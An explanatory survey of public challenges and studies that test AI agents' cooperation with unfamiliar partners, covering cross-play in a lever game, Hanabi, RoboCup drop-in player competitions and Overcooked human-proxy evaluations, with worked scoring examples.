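# Public challenges that test AI agents with unfamiliar, human-like partners

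## Why cooperation with strangers needs its own test

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent (a program or robot that picks its own actions) that can cooperate with teammates it has not trained with or agreed a plan with. People do this routinely. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes bystanders in a foreign park who run to help an injured cyclist. They don't all speak the same language, and nobody knows who has a phone, who has learned first aid or who can run fast, but they must divide up the work at once. Robots have mostly not needed this ability, because a single laboratory usually builds the whole team and tunes its members to each other. Stone and colleagues expected that to change as robots and software stayed in use past the point where people could easily rewrite them.

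Bowling and McCracken had raised the problem in 2005, according to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), and the 2010 paper defined it formally. By 2022 there was enough research to review in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues). Several groups have also run public challenges. A research team enters an agent, and the organisers pair it with partners it has never met and publish the result in a ranking. Depending on the challenge, those partners are other teams' robots, hidden programs, programs that imitate people, or people.

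### A matching game

An agent can play perfectly with copies of itself and still be useless with anyone else, as a very small game shows. Two players in separate rooms each choose from the same $n$ levers. The levers are all alike, and the players cannot talk. The team scores 1 if both pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses this game with ten levers.

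Suppose a developer trains an agent for this game by self-play, in which the agent plays with copies of itself and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. At first the copies pull levers at random. Eventually both happen to pull lever 4, and the point they earn makes them a little more likely to pull it again. After enough rounds they pull nothing else and score 1 every time, the best possible result.

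A second developer runs the same training program with different random numbers and gets a pair of agents that always pulls lever 7, which also earns a perfect score. But a team made of one agent from each pair scores 0 every time it plays.

If each training run is equally likely to settle on any of the $n$ levers, two separate runs both settle on a particular lever with probability $1/n \times 1/n$. They could agree on any of the $n$ levers, so their expected score is $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$. Testing an agent with partners trained separately from it is called cross-play. With ten levers, the agents score 1 in self-play but 0.1 on average in cross-play. Two untrained agents pulling levers at random would also average 0.1, so the training did not help the agents coordinate with strangers.

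Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the general form for two-player games. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training run $i$ produces a policy $a_i$ for the first seat and a policy $b_i$ for the second. Write $J$ for the average score of a pairing. Then

$$SP_i = J(a_i, b_i), \qquad XP_{ij} = \frac{J(a_i, b_j) + J(a_j, b_i)}{2}$$

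and a training method's cross-play score is the average of $XP_{ij}$ over all pairs of different runs. The gap between average self-play and average cross-play shows how far the agents depend on choices that a stranger could not guess.

In practice, one of the $n$ levers usually stands out. If runs settle on lever $k$ with probability $p_k$, the cross-play score is $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is at least $1/n$ and reaches 1 when every run settles on the same lever. A shared bias can therefore raise the score, but only among partners who have it.

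Language models show that such leanings can be unreliable. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a point or less. A convention is a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. "Lamp on means cat" and "lamp on means dog" are both conventions, and either earns the full 10 points if both players follow it. With a stranger, the sensible move is to remove the wall and get a certain 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either convention, but still used the lamp for "cat".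 GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite rule "the natural convention" and guessed "dog".

Much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did pay for the wall, but less often when the experimenters merely renamed the lamp's settings "red" and "blue". Results for newer models are mixed. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2. Greater general ability alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

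"Zero-shot coordination" in that title is closely related to ad hoc teamwork. Loosely, it means cooperating at first meeting. In the strict sense, the designers of all the agents may agree on one training algorithm in advance, but they then train their agents separately, and the agents meet only at the test. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammates may have been produced by any method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses the levers to show that the two problems can have different answers. Suppose one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 instead of 1. For zero-shot coordination, designers should have their agents pull that lever, because it is the only one that anybody can single out, and the agents will score 0.9 together. An agent that has to join partners trained by self-play should avoid it, since each of those partners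 has settled on one of the other nine. The agent can only guess among the nine, for an average score of 0.11. If the two agents swapped partners, both would score 0. Public challenges mostly test ad hoc teamwork, because neither rival laboratories nor human players have agreed on a common training method.

### Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four in games with four or five players. Players can see everyone's cards except their own.

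On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens, and when the tokens run out nobody can give a hint.
- Discard a card and draw a new one. This recovers a token.
- Play a card, even an unknown one, and draw a replacement. If it is the next card for its stack, it stays there. If it isn't, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

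Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team makes its third mistake, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25. Under strict scoring, which follows the published rules, a third mistake reduces the score to 0. Some researchers use lenient scoring, which lets the team keep the points it had earned, so it is worth checking which rule a reported Hanabi score uses.

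Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to give the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate uses a hint to point out one red card, that card is probably playable, because there would be little other reason to mention it.

Agents trained by self-play also develop such rules, but theirs can be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The twelve agents in that group were all trained with one method, but with different network designs and random seeds (the numbers that start off a run's random choices). They averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. A simple hand-written program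 that gives hints at random averages 5.1, according to *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the post that announced the Hanabi research software.

The collapse does not require hidden cards. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put four agents on a five-by-five grid where each could see everything, and rewarded them for reaching four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 in cross-play.

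### High cross-play without people

Self-play can be changed to avoid this problem. Kang and colleagues also trained agents alongside partners that had learned to avoid particular situations and so had found other ways to do the task. These agents scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. A simpler remedy is to reward an agent during training for keeping its choices somewhat random, a technique called entropy regularisation. Roughly speaking, this keeps the agent from settling on lever 4 just because lever 4 came up first. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) that, with a large enough reward of this kind, standard self-play reached nearly perfect cross-play between separate runs in Hanabi. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, when the reward was large enough for all the runs to produce the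 same strategy, that strategy was very poor.

Most researchers measure cross-play by pairing runs of a single program that differ only in random seed, although strict zero-shot coordination involves separate developers who each write their own version. Wolski and colleagues imitated that situation with 11 variants of the code for one training method. In Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, which is no real difference. This suggests that pairing runs of a single program may be a reasonable substitute, but they tested only one method in one game.

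But all of these partners are programs, and training runs can arrive at the same choice for reasons that don't apply to human players. In the lever game, a quirk of the software might make every run choose lever 4. The cross-play score would then be a perfect 1, but a person who pulled the first lever would still get nothing.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that an agent can play well with near-copies of itself and still do badly with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game of Hanabi with each of two agents. The first, a strong self-play agent, averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but 9.15 with people. The second was trained with Other-Play, which shuffles the card colours separately for each player so that no rule can depend on a particular colour. It averaged 15.75 with people. Both averages with people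 use lenient scoring, which counts points from games in which the team loses all three lives. That happened in 85% of the self-play agent's games and 45% of the Other-Play agent's. Strict scoring would have given those games zero, so the averages would have been at most 3.75 for the self-play agent and 13.75 for the Other-Play agent. Twenty players is a small sample.

### Stand-ins for people

Testing every agent with people is hard. Bard and colleagues note that researchers have to find suitable players, collect enough games before they get tired, and deal with those who quit as soon as a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the data. People also learn as they play, so Hu and colleagues had to alternate which agent each player met first. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study, with ethical approval,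 in which 100 participants will play alone and with four types of agent. A laboratory can perhaps do that once for a finished paper, but not for every new version of an agent, and a rival who wants to repeat the comparison next year will have to find different people.

Researchers build a human proxy, a program trained to play as people do, and use it as the test partner in place of a person. They usually start with behavioural cloning, which means collecting records of human games and training a policy to predict the action the person took in each recorded situation. The proxy can play thousands of games for little money, and every entrant gets the same partner.

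Because the test partner is always the same, however, entrants can also train against it. The policy that scores highest with a given partner or pool of partners is called the best response to it, and anyone with a copy of the test partner can search for that policy. If the official partner in the lever game always pulls lever 3, an entrant who knows this can submit an agent that does the same and scores a perfect 1 without having learned anything about cooperating with strangers. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, kept their Hanabi proxies on a server for this reason.

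Keeping the test partners secret addresses overfitting to them, but it doesn't make them more like people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners* notes that researchers rarely check predictive validity directly, meaning how well scores or rankings with test partners predict those with real people.

### The parts of a challenge

In 2010, Stone and colleagues proposed a scoring procedure that is still a good template. An evaluator draws a team from a pool of agents that can do the task, replaces a random member with the first candidate, and records the score. The evaluator then repeats this with the second candidate, keeping the task and the teammates the same. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better teammate for that pool. In their version, the candidates knew what was in the pool but not which teammates they would get. Challenges with held-out partners are stricter,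 because entrants can neither train with those partners nor inspect them.

A public challenge built along these lines has five parts, in this order:

1. Registration. The organisers find out who is entering, and they can limit how many attempts each entrant gets.
2. Submission or remote play. Either the entrants hand over their agent for the organisers to run, or they keep it on their own computers and exchange moves with the organisers' server.
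3. Hidden partners. The organisers choose a partner pool and decide how much the entrants may know about it.
4. Scoring. The organisers turn many games into one number. An average and a median can rank the same agents differently, and in Hanabi the treatment of the third mistake can matter more than either.
5. A leaderboard, which puts the results of different entrants side by side.

Stone and colleagues also suggested trying the idea at RoboCup, the international robot football competition. RoboCup already brought together robots from many laboratories, and the organisers could put some of them on one team without letting their programmers confer.

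## RoboCup drop-in games: robots from different laboratories on one team

Three RoboCup leagues held drop-in player challenges in 2013. Laboratories that normally entered a whole team each contributed one or two players, and the organisers combined these into mixed teams that played football against each other.

*The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes the first year of the drop-in games. Six laboratories entered in the Standard Platform League, where everyone uses the same robot, a 57-centimetre humanoid called the Nao, and only the software differs. Ten entered in the 3D simulation league, where a simulated Nao must still walk and keep its balance. Nine entered in the 2D simulation league, where the players are discs on a flat field and can simply choose to dash, turn or kick.

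The Standard Platform League drew its teams at random and played four games. The simulation leagues used a short algorithm that filled the two teams one place at a time, picking whoever had played the fewest games so far. It broke ties first in favour of whoever had faced the fewest of the players already on the opposing team, then in favour of whoever had played alongside the fewest of those already on the team being filled. It scheduled games until every entrant had played against every other, which took seven games in 2D and four in 3D.

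Most of the 2D entrants had built their players on the same published program, which included default formations for teams of eleven. Players from different laboratories could have used these formations to coordinate without any ad hoc teamwork, so the organisers cut the teams to seven.

The organisers also published a communication protocol. In the Standard Platform League, a robot could broadcast its own position, the ball's position and velocity, the uncertainty in both positions, how long ago it last saw the ball, and whether it had fallen over or was serving a penalty. The protocol was optional, and in the 3D league only one entrant used it, the University of Texas team UT Austin Villa, which included some of the organisers.

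### Three years of rule changes

The physical-robot contest grew quickly. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), who helped write the rules, detail each year's version in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for league teams | Optional | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Players | 6 | 25 registered, 23 ranked | 27 |
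| Games | 4 of 5 minutes | 15 of 20 minutes | 19 of 10 minutes |
| Messages to teammates | Optional | Compulsory, unchecked | Compulsory, checked |
| Team result | Goal difference | Goal difference | Win 2, draw 1, loss 0, absent −2 |
| Judges per game | 3 | 6 | 4, plus a head judge |
| Intended weight of judges' marks | Half | Half | Two thirds |

The 2014 protocol added fields for a robot's intended role, where it was walking and where it planned to shoot. Some robots sent nothing, or sent false data. In 2015 the organisers added a field for suggesting teammates' roles, and they let a robot play only if it filled in the required fields and sent at least 20 messages a minute.

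The organizers announced each line-up between half an hour and a few hours before the match. The 2015 rules barred any code change after the announcement that would tell a robot who its teammates were or how good they were (RoboCup, 2015).

### From a team's result to one player's score

To score individual players from team results, the organisers gave each player the average goal difference of its teams across all its games. Because a player's teammates keep changing, their contributions should even out over enough games.

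Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, play two against two in all three possible line-ups:

| Game | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C and D | 3–1 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| A and C against B and D | 2–1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A and D against B and C | 1–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

A comes out on top, although nobody recorded who scored the goals.

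Three games cover every line-up here, but the real challenges played far fewer than all the possible line-ups, and this affected the rankings. After RoboCup 2013, MacAlpine and colleagues took the programs that the 2D entrants had released and played all 840 possible line-ups five times each. AUTMasterminds, which had finished last of nine teams at RoboCup, came third. In a similar replay of the 3D challenge, the winner dropped to fourth and UT Austin Villa rose from joint seventh to second. The replays ran on different computers, which may have changed how some players behaved, but some of the official placings were clearly mostly luck.

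Nobody can replay thousands of games with physical robots, so the Standard Platform League added human judges. In 2013, three judges scored each robot's teamwork from 0 to 10. In 2014, they awarded 1 to 4 points for a sensible pass and 1 to 3 for receiving one, and deducted 2 for pushing a teammate. They also scored each robot's participation in each half from −10 to +10. A robot that never left the sideline got −20 for that half.

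The organisers then had to combine the two measures. Write $G$ for a player's average goal difference and $J$ for its average mark from the judges. The 2014 score was

$$100 \times \frac{G - G_{min}}{G_{max} - G_{min}} + 100 \times \frac{J - J_{min}}{J_{max} - J_{min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are those of the worst and best players in the competition. In the example, A gets 100 points for goals, B gets 67, C gets 33 and D gets 0. Say the judges' averages are 2 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D. That adds 50 points for A, 100 for B, 75 for C and none for D, so B wins with 167 and A is second with 150.

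Now suppose that D breaks down, misses most of its games and averages −16 from the judges, while everything else stays the same. The judges' scale now runs from −16 to 4, so A's mark of 2 is worth 90 points instead of 50. A now wins with 190 points to B's unchanged 167, even though the judges gave both teams the same marks as before.

Something similar happened in 2014. The Mexican team UTH-CAR's robot was absent or inactive for most of its games and averaged −15.6, which squeezed 17 of the 23 players into the top 30 points of the judges' scale. The 2015 rules therefore excluded players with negative averages. In 2013, the organisers had stretched the goal differences over a range of about 21 points but left the judges' marks in a range of about 3, so goals dominated. In 2015 they made the opposite mistake, and the marks counted for more than the planned two thirds. The German team HULKs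 finished sixth that year despite having the second-best match results.

### What the judges rewarded

The organisers wanted judges because some laboratories had written better walking and kicking software than others, and a judge can credit a clumsy robot for getting into useful positions. Genter and colleagues also argue that the judges' marks measured something that game results did not. The correlation between players' ranks on the two measures was 0.83 in 2013, but 0.36 in 2014 and 0.51 in 2015.

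That argument is weaker than it looks, because two noisy measures of the same thing would also correlate weakly, and the judges' marks were noisy. The competing teams had to supply the judges, and some judges were told shortly before kick-off. Judges were often confused about when to give bonuses. They rarely wrote down the justifications that the 2014 rules required, partly because the game moved too fast. Genter and colleagues concede that the marks probably only loosely approximated how good a teammate each robot was. They recommend using the same three experienced judges for every match, though that would be a heavy workload at a busy tournament.

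Entrants also adapted to the judges. From 2014 the league asked each team for a paragraph about its strategy and published the answers. In RoboCup's *2014 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2014), the British team EdInferno says its player avoided playing in goal because "looking active, passing and scoring were better rewarded". Other teams reasoned the same way, and goalkeepers were rare that year. In 2015 judges gave every robot 5 out of 10 each for positioning and participation unless it did something remarkable, and more robots played in goal.

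B-Human, a team from Bremen that won in 2013 and 2014, normally played without passing. It switched passing on for drop-in games because judges gave points for it, according to RoboCup's *2015 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2015). This was roughly what the organisers had hoped for, though they saw only a few attempted passes that year. According to RoboCup's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2016), B-Human's robot then began pointing at a teammate when it passed or left the ball to it, and waving while it waited for a pass. The team reasoned that judges and spectators could not otherwise tell whether the robot's actions were intentional.

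In 2015, the American team RoboCanes reported that ignoring the positions its teammates sent "makes our player look much better" and gets it to the ball more often, but acknowledged that this "obviously" would not work for an entire team. Seven of the 19 entrants that described their use of messages that year ignored all of them. They had some reason to, since many robots misjudged where they were on the field and so broadcast false positions. A few teams used cleverer methods. B-Human's robot, for example, compared each teammate's reports of the ball with what it saw itself, and trusted the teammate only after several reports matched. But HTWK, the Leipzig team that won in 2015, ignored every message in 2016 because its tests had shown that this worked better.

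Relying little on teammates may be close to the best strategy in a pool of unreliable robots, but it may also have made the best players worse at playing with each other. In 2014 the top five drop-in players formed a team and lost 4–2 to the league champion, rUNSWift from Australia, which had conceded only one goal in seven main-tournament games. In 2015 the top five, four of them from the same laboratories as before, lost 5–0 to the same champion, and several of them chased the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the drop-in players had been programmed not to rely on teammates and could not adjust to good ones. One game a year is weak evidence, but the explanation fits what the teams wrote.

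### Separating skill from teamwork

The simulation leagues had no judges, so a player could win on goal difference just by being fast and strong. *UT Austin Villa* (MacAlpine, Hanna and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team won all 19 of its games in the main 3D tournament of 2015 and also won the drop-in challenge. Goal difference had depended little on cooperation in 2013 too. In the replayed games, the team's player averaged +0.78, but a version that only dribbled and never kicked the ball averaged +1.37, because the player was usually better than its teammates and giving them the ball was a mistake.

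Skill alone didn't guarantee a good result, though. WrightEagle had the best main-tournament result of the nine teams in the 2D challenge of 2013 but came last in the replay, with an average of −6.2.

MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, proposed estimating skill separately and subtracting it. First, every entrant plays every other in games where each team consists of copies of one player. The average goal difference when copies of $a$ play copies of $b$ is $relSkill(a,b)$. If a mixed team's strength were just the average of its members' strengths, these numbers would predict the result of any mixed game. Averaged over all the line-ups that include $a$, with $N$ entrants and $K$ players on each side, the prediction comes to

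$$skillAGD(a) = \frac{1}{K(N-1)} \sum_{b \neq a} relSkill(a,b)$$

AGD stands for average goal difference. The comparisons between other players drop out, because for every line-up with $c$ beside $a$ and $b$ against it there is another with $b$ and $c$ exchanged. The teamwork score is whatever remains of the player's actual average in mixed games:

$$teamworkAGD(a) = dropinAGD(a) - skillAGD(a)$$

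In the example of the four players, suppose that a team of As beats a team of Bs by 3 goals on average, Cs by 4 and Ds by 5. A's predicted average is then $(3+4+5)/(2 \times 3) = 2$. Its actual average was +1, so its teamwork score is −1. If Bs beat Cs by 1 and Ds by 2, and Cs beat Ds by 1, the other three players all score +0.33. A is the best footballer and tops the original ranking, but its teams did one goal worse on average than predicted.

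To test the method, MacAlpine and Stone made a normal player and a bad teammate at each of five top walking speeds. The bad teammates went for the ball even when a teammate from another program was closer. Over 1,260 games, the fastest bad teammate had the third-best average goal difference of the ten players, but the teamwork score ranked all five normal players above all five bad teammates.

When speeds varied more widely, however, slow players got teamwork scores that were too high, presumably because one slow player hurts a mixed team less than the heavy defeats of an entirely slow team would suggest. MacAlpine and Stone corrected for this by adding several players known to have the same teamwork but different skill. They calculated the correction that would bring each of these players' teamwork scores to zero and fitted a curve through those corrections. The curve gives a correction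 for an entrant of any skill.

They applied this to the ten programs from the 2015 3D challenge. Compared with the ranking by goal difference, UT Austin Villa, their own team, stayed first and FCPortugal second, while FUT-K fell from third to sixth and magmaOffenburg rose from fifth to third. The last two places did not change. Most of the players with low scores got in their teammates' way when going for the ball, which suggests that the scores reflected real differences between players.

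But the teamwork scores depend heavily on the curve, which is based on five players that differ only in walking speed. HfutEngine3D, the least skilful of the ten, had the highest teamwork score before the correction and came eighth after it. The mixed-game averages are estimates too, because MacAlpine and Stone played 1,000 of the 378,378 possible line-ups and used a regression model to fill in the rest. A laboratory whose players coordinate unusually well with copies of themselves will also win more of the games used to measure skill, so the method will overestimate their skill and underestimate their teamwork with strangers. MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge that coordination may affect those results.

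### A changing pool of robots

The physical-robot competition ran for a fourth year in 2016, when it was voluntary again and almost every team applied. Genter and colleagues planned to continue it for the foreseeable future, but RoboCup removed it from the 2017 rule book and introduced a Mixed Team Tournament, in which two laboratories announced their partnership when they applied to compete. Four pairs played eight games with six robots on each side, and RoboCup (2017) lists B-HULKs, a pairing of B-Human and HULKs, as the winner. The organisers hoped to vary the pairings in later years. But in 2017 the laboratories knew well in advance who they would play with and could write software to connect their robots, so the tournament no longer tested robots with unfamiliar partners.

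The Humanoid League, where laboratories can build their own robots, took up drop-in games in the same year. In *Robots as Individuals in the Humanoid League*, Paetzel, Baltes and Gerndt (2016) had argued for these games partly because the league planned to require more and bigger robots, and a laboratory might be able to afford only one. They also wanted referees to apply stricter rules than the judges had used. For example, a pass would earn a point if the ball stopped within 30 centimetres of a teammate, and touching a teammate for more than a second would usually lose one. The two leagues have since merged, and the combined league held its first competition in 2026, according to RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026).

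In all the drop-in games, a player's partners came from the other entrants. The entrants changed every year, so nobody could tell from the scores whether a laboratory's player had become a better teammate or just had better partners. The partners were also partly familiar. Four of the top five players in 2014 came from laboratories that had already taken part in a trial competition at that year's German Open. In 2016 the American team Northern Bites made its player more likely to attack because it had read the previous year's strategies and seen that most teams defended.

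All the players were robots. People only programmed them, refereed and judged. A laboratory could learn from these games to distrust a Nao's report of its own position, but that lesson would not apply to human teammates, who don't broadcast their coordinates.

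## Overcooked: imitations of people become test partners

Overcooked is a video game in which players share a kitchen and race to serve meals. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified two-cook version to test whether agents that had played only with programs could work with people. This was a research study rather than a contest, but it introduced a way to make test partners from recorded human games, which later work copied.

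The kitchen is a grid, and both cooks can see all of it. On each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the square in front of it, for example to pick up an onion. A soup needs three onions in a pot and 20 steps of cooking. Then a cook has to put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points.

Carroll and colleagues expected self-play agents to do worse in Overcooked than in competitive games such as Go. An agent usually benefits when its opponent makes a mistake, but a partner's mistake hurts it, especially if its plan depends on perfect play. In their example, an agent chooses a plan that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes the wrong move and they earn 1 point.

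### One set of recordings, two clones

The study went through these steps:

1. Record people playing together. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchens. They discarded games that scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone.
2. Split the recordings for each kitchen into two halves at random.
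3. Use behavioural cloning to train one imitation of a human player, or clone, on each half.
4. Train an agent to score as well as possible with the first clone, the practice clone.
5. Test the agent with the second clone, which it has never met.

The agent from step 4 is an approximate best response to a behavioural clone, so it is called BR-BC in the 2025 Hanabi challenge. Carroll and colleagues call it PPO<sub>BC</sub>, after their learning algorithm. In four of the kitchens, they first trained it with self-play and gradually introduced the clone, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

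The clones sometimes walked into each other over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in one place. They also trained five versions of each clone and picked the pair by hand. They chose a test clone that scored slightly higher than the practice clone because they thought a real person would probably outscore an imitation.

Results from a planning program show why the split matters. The program did well when it planned with an exact copy of the test clone. When it planned with the practice clone and was then paired with the test clone, it often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing, even though both clones came from the same batch of recordings.

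But the split only protects against the quirks of one clone. Both clones learned from the same kind of data, used the same 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, and followed the same rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the practice clone is probably closer to the test clone than to a real person, which gives BR-BC an advantage in the simulated test that it won't have with people.

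### The test clone and 60 people

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent, either BR-BC, a self-play agent or an agent from population-based training. In population-based training, three agents practised with each other, and the training program periodically replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. Carroll and colleagues published the scores as charts, so the table shows the order of the agents instead of points.

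| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Clones paired with themselves | BR-BC against the other two, with the test clone | BR-BC against the other two, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Cooks block each other | Mostly like an average person | Ahead | Ahead |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each side suits different jobs | Mostly like an average person | Ahead | Ahead |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks must go round the same way | Mostly like an average person | Ahead | Ahead |
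| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make a soup alone | Much worse | Ahead | About level with the better one |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across is quicker than carrying them round | Much worse | Ahead | About level with the better one |

The ranking held in the three kitchens where the clones played about as well as people. In the other two, BR-BC lost its lead. Carroll and colleagues suspect this happened because BR-BC had trained with a poor imitation and so was prepared for the wrong behavior from its partner. Tests with the clone could not reveal the problem because the test clone was just as poor an imitation in those kitchens.

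BR-BC's advantage was also smaller overall with people than with the clone. One likely reason is that people learn during a game. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route, even if its partner was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved. The clone couldn't learn, so testing with it made the self-play agents look worse than they were.

The human result is a bit fragile. BR-BC's lead over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers removed 41 games across the three agents. Some of these were broken or incomplete, and in others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games put back, the lead fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Arguably those games should count, since real users will also behave this way. The human and simulation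 results also come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and reran only the simulations.

### Fictitious Co-Play: practice without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for BR-BC's success. Clones behave less predictably than self-play agents, so perhaps any partner that led the agent into more varied situations would have worked as well, human-like or not. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training had not helped, but that population had only three agents.

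Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a much more varied population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in random seed. It keeps three saved copies of each: from before training, from when the agent had reached half its final score, and from the end of training. This gives 96 partners, ranging from ones that can barely play to ones that play well. The method then trains a new agent as the best response to the whole pool. The 96 partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

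Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with a self-play agent, a population of 32 agents that trained together, and their own version of BR-BC. They made their clones from only five recorded games per kitchen, half for practice and half for testing.

With the test clone, the Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 10.6 soups per game. It beat the other three methods in every kitchen, including BR-BC, which had trained with a clone of the same kind. When the agent trained only with the finished versions of its 32 partners, without their early checkpoints, its average fell to 4.7. The number of partners mattered less, with averages of 8.4 soups for four partners and 10.8 for 128.

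In the human test, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents and earned ten cents per soup. As with the test clone, Fictitious Co-Play delivered the most soups overall and BR-BC beat self-play (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The agent trained without early checkpoints also did much worse with people. Fictitious Co-Play had won in every kitchen with the clone, but with people it tied with other agents in some kitchens.

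This is better evidence than the 2019 study because more people took part and each played with agents of every type. It was still a fairly easy test of the clone, because Strouse and colleagues had used scores with the clone and other programs to choose which agents people would play with. Nobody found out whether an agent that did badly with the programs would have done well with people.

After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over each alternative, though the result against BR-BC was only just significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred BR-BC to the agent from the population of 32, although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered. Scoring each agent with a copy of itself would not measure such preferences. One participant complained that some partners seemed to "get 'stuck' until I moved out of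 their way".

### Studies with people since then

BR-BC and Fictitious Co-Play now serve mostly as baselines for newer methods. One criticism of Fictitious Co-Play is that a single best response to a large pool of partners can become a generalist that plays passably with all of them without adapting to any. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. Bob learns the answer after each round, so he could gradually work out Alice's code. As the pool of practice partners grew, a single best response playing Bob fell behind an agent that identified Alice's type and chose a specialist to play with her.

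TALENTS takes a similar approach, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, tested it with people. It learns from recorded games between programs, sorts their styles of play into $K$ types, and trains one agent that can adjust its play to each type. During a game, the agent gives each type $c$ a weight $w_c$. After every step it checks how much probability $p_c$ each type had given to the partner's actual move, and updates the weights:

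$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c \, p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_k w_k \, p_k^{\,\eta}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the agent learns, and $\alpha$ is a small share of the total weight that it spreads evenly over all the types. Suppose there are two types with equal weights, $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the partner picks up a dish, which the first type would do with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, the new weights are 0.77 and 0.23. However long the partner keeps behaving like the first type, the second type's weight can't fall below 0.05, so the agent can shift its weights quickly if the partner does something different. When the researchers swapped in a new partner halfway through a game, a version without the evenly spread share failed to adjust.

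The human study used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. Each of 119 participants played three four-minute games in one kitchen: with TALENTS, with a plain best response to the same pool, and with GAMMA, which also generates artificial practice partners but does not sort them into types. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents, and participants rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response.

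However, that score comparison combines three kitchens. In tests with unfamiliar programs, TALENTS had scored lower than the plain best response in Forced Coordination, with 57 points to 79 when using the most varied practice pool. The combined result doesn't show whether this also happened with people.

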